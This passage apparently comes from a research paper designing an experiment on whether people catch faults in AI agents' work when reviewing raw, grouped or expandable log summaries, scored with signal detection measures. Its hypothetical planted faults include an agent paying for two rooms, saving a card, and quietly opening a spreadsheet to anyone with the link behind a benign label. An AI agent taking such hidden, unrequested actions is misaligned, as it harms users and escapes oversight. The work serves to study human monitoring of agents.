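The table gives one possible fault for each kind of summary error, using variations of the hotel log. In every version, the user asked for one room under €400 and for Ana to receive the March totals.

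| Error in the summary | Fault in the agent's work | Matched correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced boundary: the payment is under "Send the totals" | Pays for two rooms | Pays for one room |
| Too coarse: the whole hotel task is one step | Saves the card | Leaves the box empty |
| Too fine: the hotel search takes up five steps | Saves the card | Leaves the box empty |
| Merged tasks: copying the totals is under "Find a hotel" | Copies the February totals | Copies the March totals |
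| Usual purpose: "Complete the booking" | Finds a room for €380 but leaves without confirming | Confirms the booking |
| Hidden action: "Email Ana the figures" | Opens the spreadsheet to anyone with the link | Leaves the sharing setting alone |

Each faulty run should also appear with an accurate summary, such as "Email Ana the figures and open the spreadsheet to anyone with the link". If people notice the fault with that summary but not with the shorter one, the shorter summary caused them to miss it. If they miss it with both, they may not have understood why the change mattered.

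The matched runs should differ only in the fault, so that participants can't use the length of the log as a clue. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a template, although its judges were five language models. The models approved or rejected restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one of the user's criteria. When a recommendation broke a criterion, the reviews always contained the evidence. The researchers then varied how much detail the models received about the checking that had supposedly taken place.

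If the display shows only labels and "Email Ana the figures" leaves out the sharing change, the faulty run looks identical to its matched correct run. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate should then be equal except for chance. This condition is still worth including because it shows how often people raise an alarm with no evidence either way. In the expandable display, the same labels test whether people open the step.

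After each run, participants would accept the work or object to it, name any problem, and rate their confidence. The display would then disappear, and they would answer a few questions about the run, such as which spreadsheet the totals came from. Software would record how long they took and which steps they opened. An objection to a faulty run should count as a hit only if the participant names the planted fault. Otherwise, someone who objected to the choice of hotel would get credit for finding the open spreadsheet.

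Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing studies. Detecting a difference between hit rates of 60 and 80 percent takes about 80 judgments of faulty runs per display, assuming the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference. Researchers would need about 480 judgments per display to examine six kinds of summary error separately.

If each participant judged four faulty and four correct runs in each display, the study would need 120 people, each judging 24 runs. Judgments in the controlled study took just under four minutes on average, so each person would need about an hour and a half. The versions with accurate summaries would add to this. A smaller first study could test only hidden actions and usual-purpose labels, the two errors most likely to falsely reassure users.

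### Detection and readiness to raise alarms

People may report fewer faults in one display than in another because the faults are harder to see there, or because the display makes them less inclined to report faults. Signal detection theory measures these two effects with separate scores.

- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A d′ of 0 means people can't tell faulty runs from correct ones, and higher values mean they are better at telling them apart. A positive c means they are reluctant to raise an alarm, and a negative c means they are quick to raise one.

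The function has no finite value at 0 or 1. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which scores how well people spot hazards in photographs, deals with this by replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. Someone who caught ten out of ten faults would get a rate of 0.95.

Suppose the experiment produced these results, which are invented, from equal numbers of faulty and correct runs:

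| Display | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Grouped | 40% | 10% | 65% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Expandable | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

For the raw log, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Their difference gives a d′ of about 1.10, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives a c of 0.29.

With grouped logs, people found 40 percent of the faults instead of 60, but they also raised half as many false alarms. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell good runs from bad ones, hardly changed. Grouping had mainly made them less willing to report a fault. A warning that the labels may omit things might be enough to correct that. The expandable display increased the number of faults people found without adding false alarms, so it made them better at detecting faults.

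Accuracy can also fall when judges get better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. When Chen and colleagues gave their model judges a more detailed account of the checking, accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, although d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. The judges still caught nearly every error, but they had become stricter, rejecting 60 percent of correct recommendations instead of 39 percent. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar point about people who use AI advice: measures of accuracy and agreement can miss a change in how much evidence they require.

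A higher d′ isn't enough to decide which display to use, because missed errors and false alarms aren't equally bad. Based on Chen and colleagues' figures, the detailed account was worth having only if a missed error was about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. That may be a reasonable ratio for a payment the user can't reverse, but not for a badly formatted table.

### Would people check as carefully at work?

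People in an experiment know they are being tested, and they have nothing else to do. Participants in the controlled study could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, particularly for low-stakes tasks. Developers also said in interviews that they spot-check agents' work. If users at work barely check the work, hit rates measured in a laboratory will be too high.

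Laboratory tests can also underestimate how often users catch errors. One programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues reported checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes, and someone whose own payment card is at risk may check more carefully than a volunteer making a pretend hotel booking. So although laboratory hit rates are probably too high for routine work, they are not a strict upper limit.

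The number of faults is a more serious problem, because people in an experiment where half the runs are faulty soon learn to expect trouble. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But if one success makes people relax, a user whose agent has worked well for a month will be much less alert than a volunteer in such an experiment.

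This affects some displays more than others. Suppose a label in an expandable display hides the sharing change, and users detect it 80 percent of the time if they open the step and raise an alarm 10 percent of the time if they don't. In a laboratory where 90 percent open the step, the hit rate is 73 percent. At work, where perhaps 30 percent do, it falls to 31 percent. The grouped display stays at 10 percent in both places because it has nothing to open. The expandable display would still be better at work, but by much less than in the laboratory.

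Scores for the raw log could fall even further. A volunteer may read all sixteen events of the hotel log, but few people at work would read a thousand, and they might learn more from twenty imperfect labels. The objection therefore raises the possibility that the raw and grouped displays would change order as well as score lower. The experiment is mainly meant to compare those two displays.

Researchers could test this by running a second version with long logs, another task to do at the same time, and a fault in only one run out of 20. Collecting 80 judgments of faulty runs would then require 1,600 runs per display. An easier check is to record how often people open steps during ordinary work, with their consent, and compare this with the laboratory rate. If the rates are similar, the laboratory results are easier to trust. If people rarely open steps at work, results from the grouped display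 better predict what they will notice, even when their own product has an expandable display.
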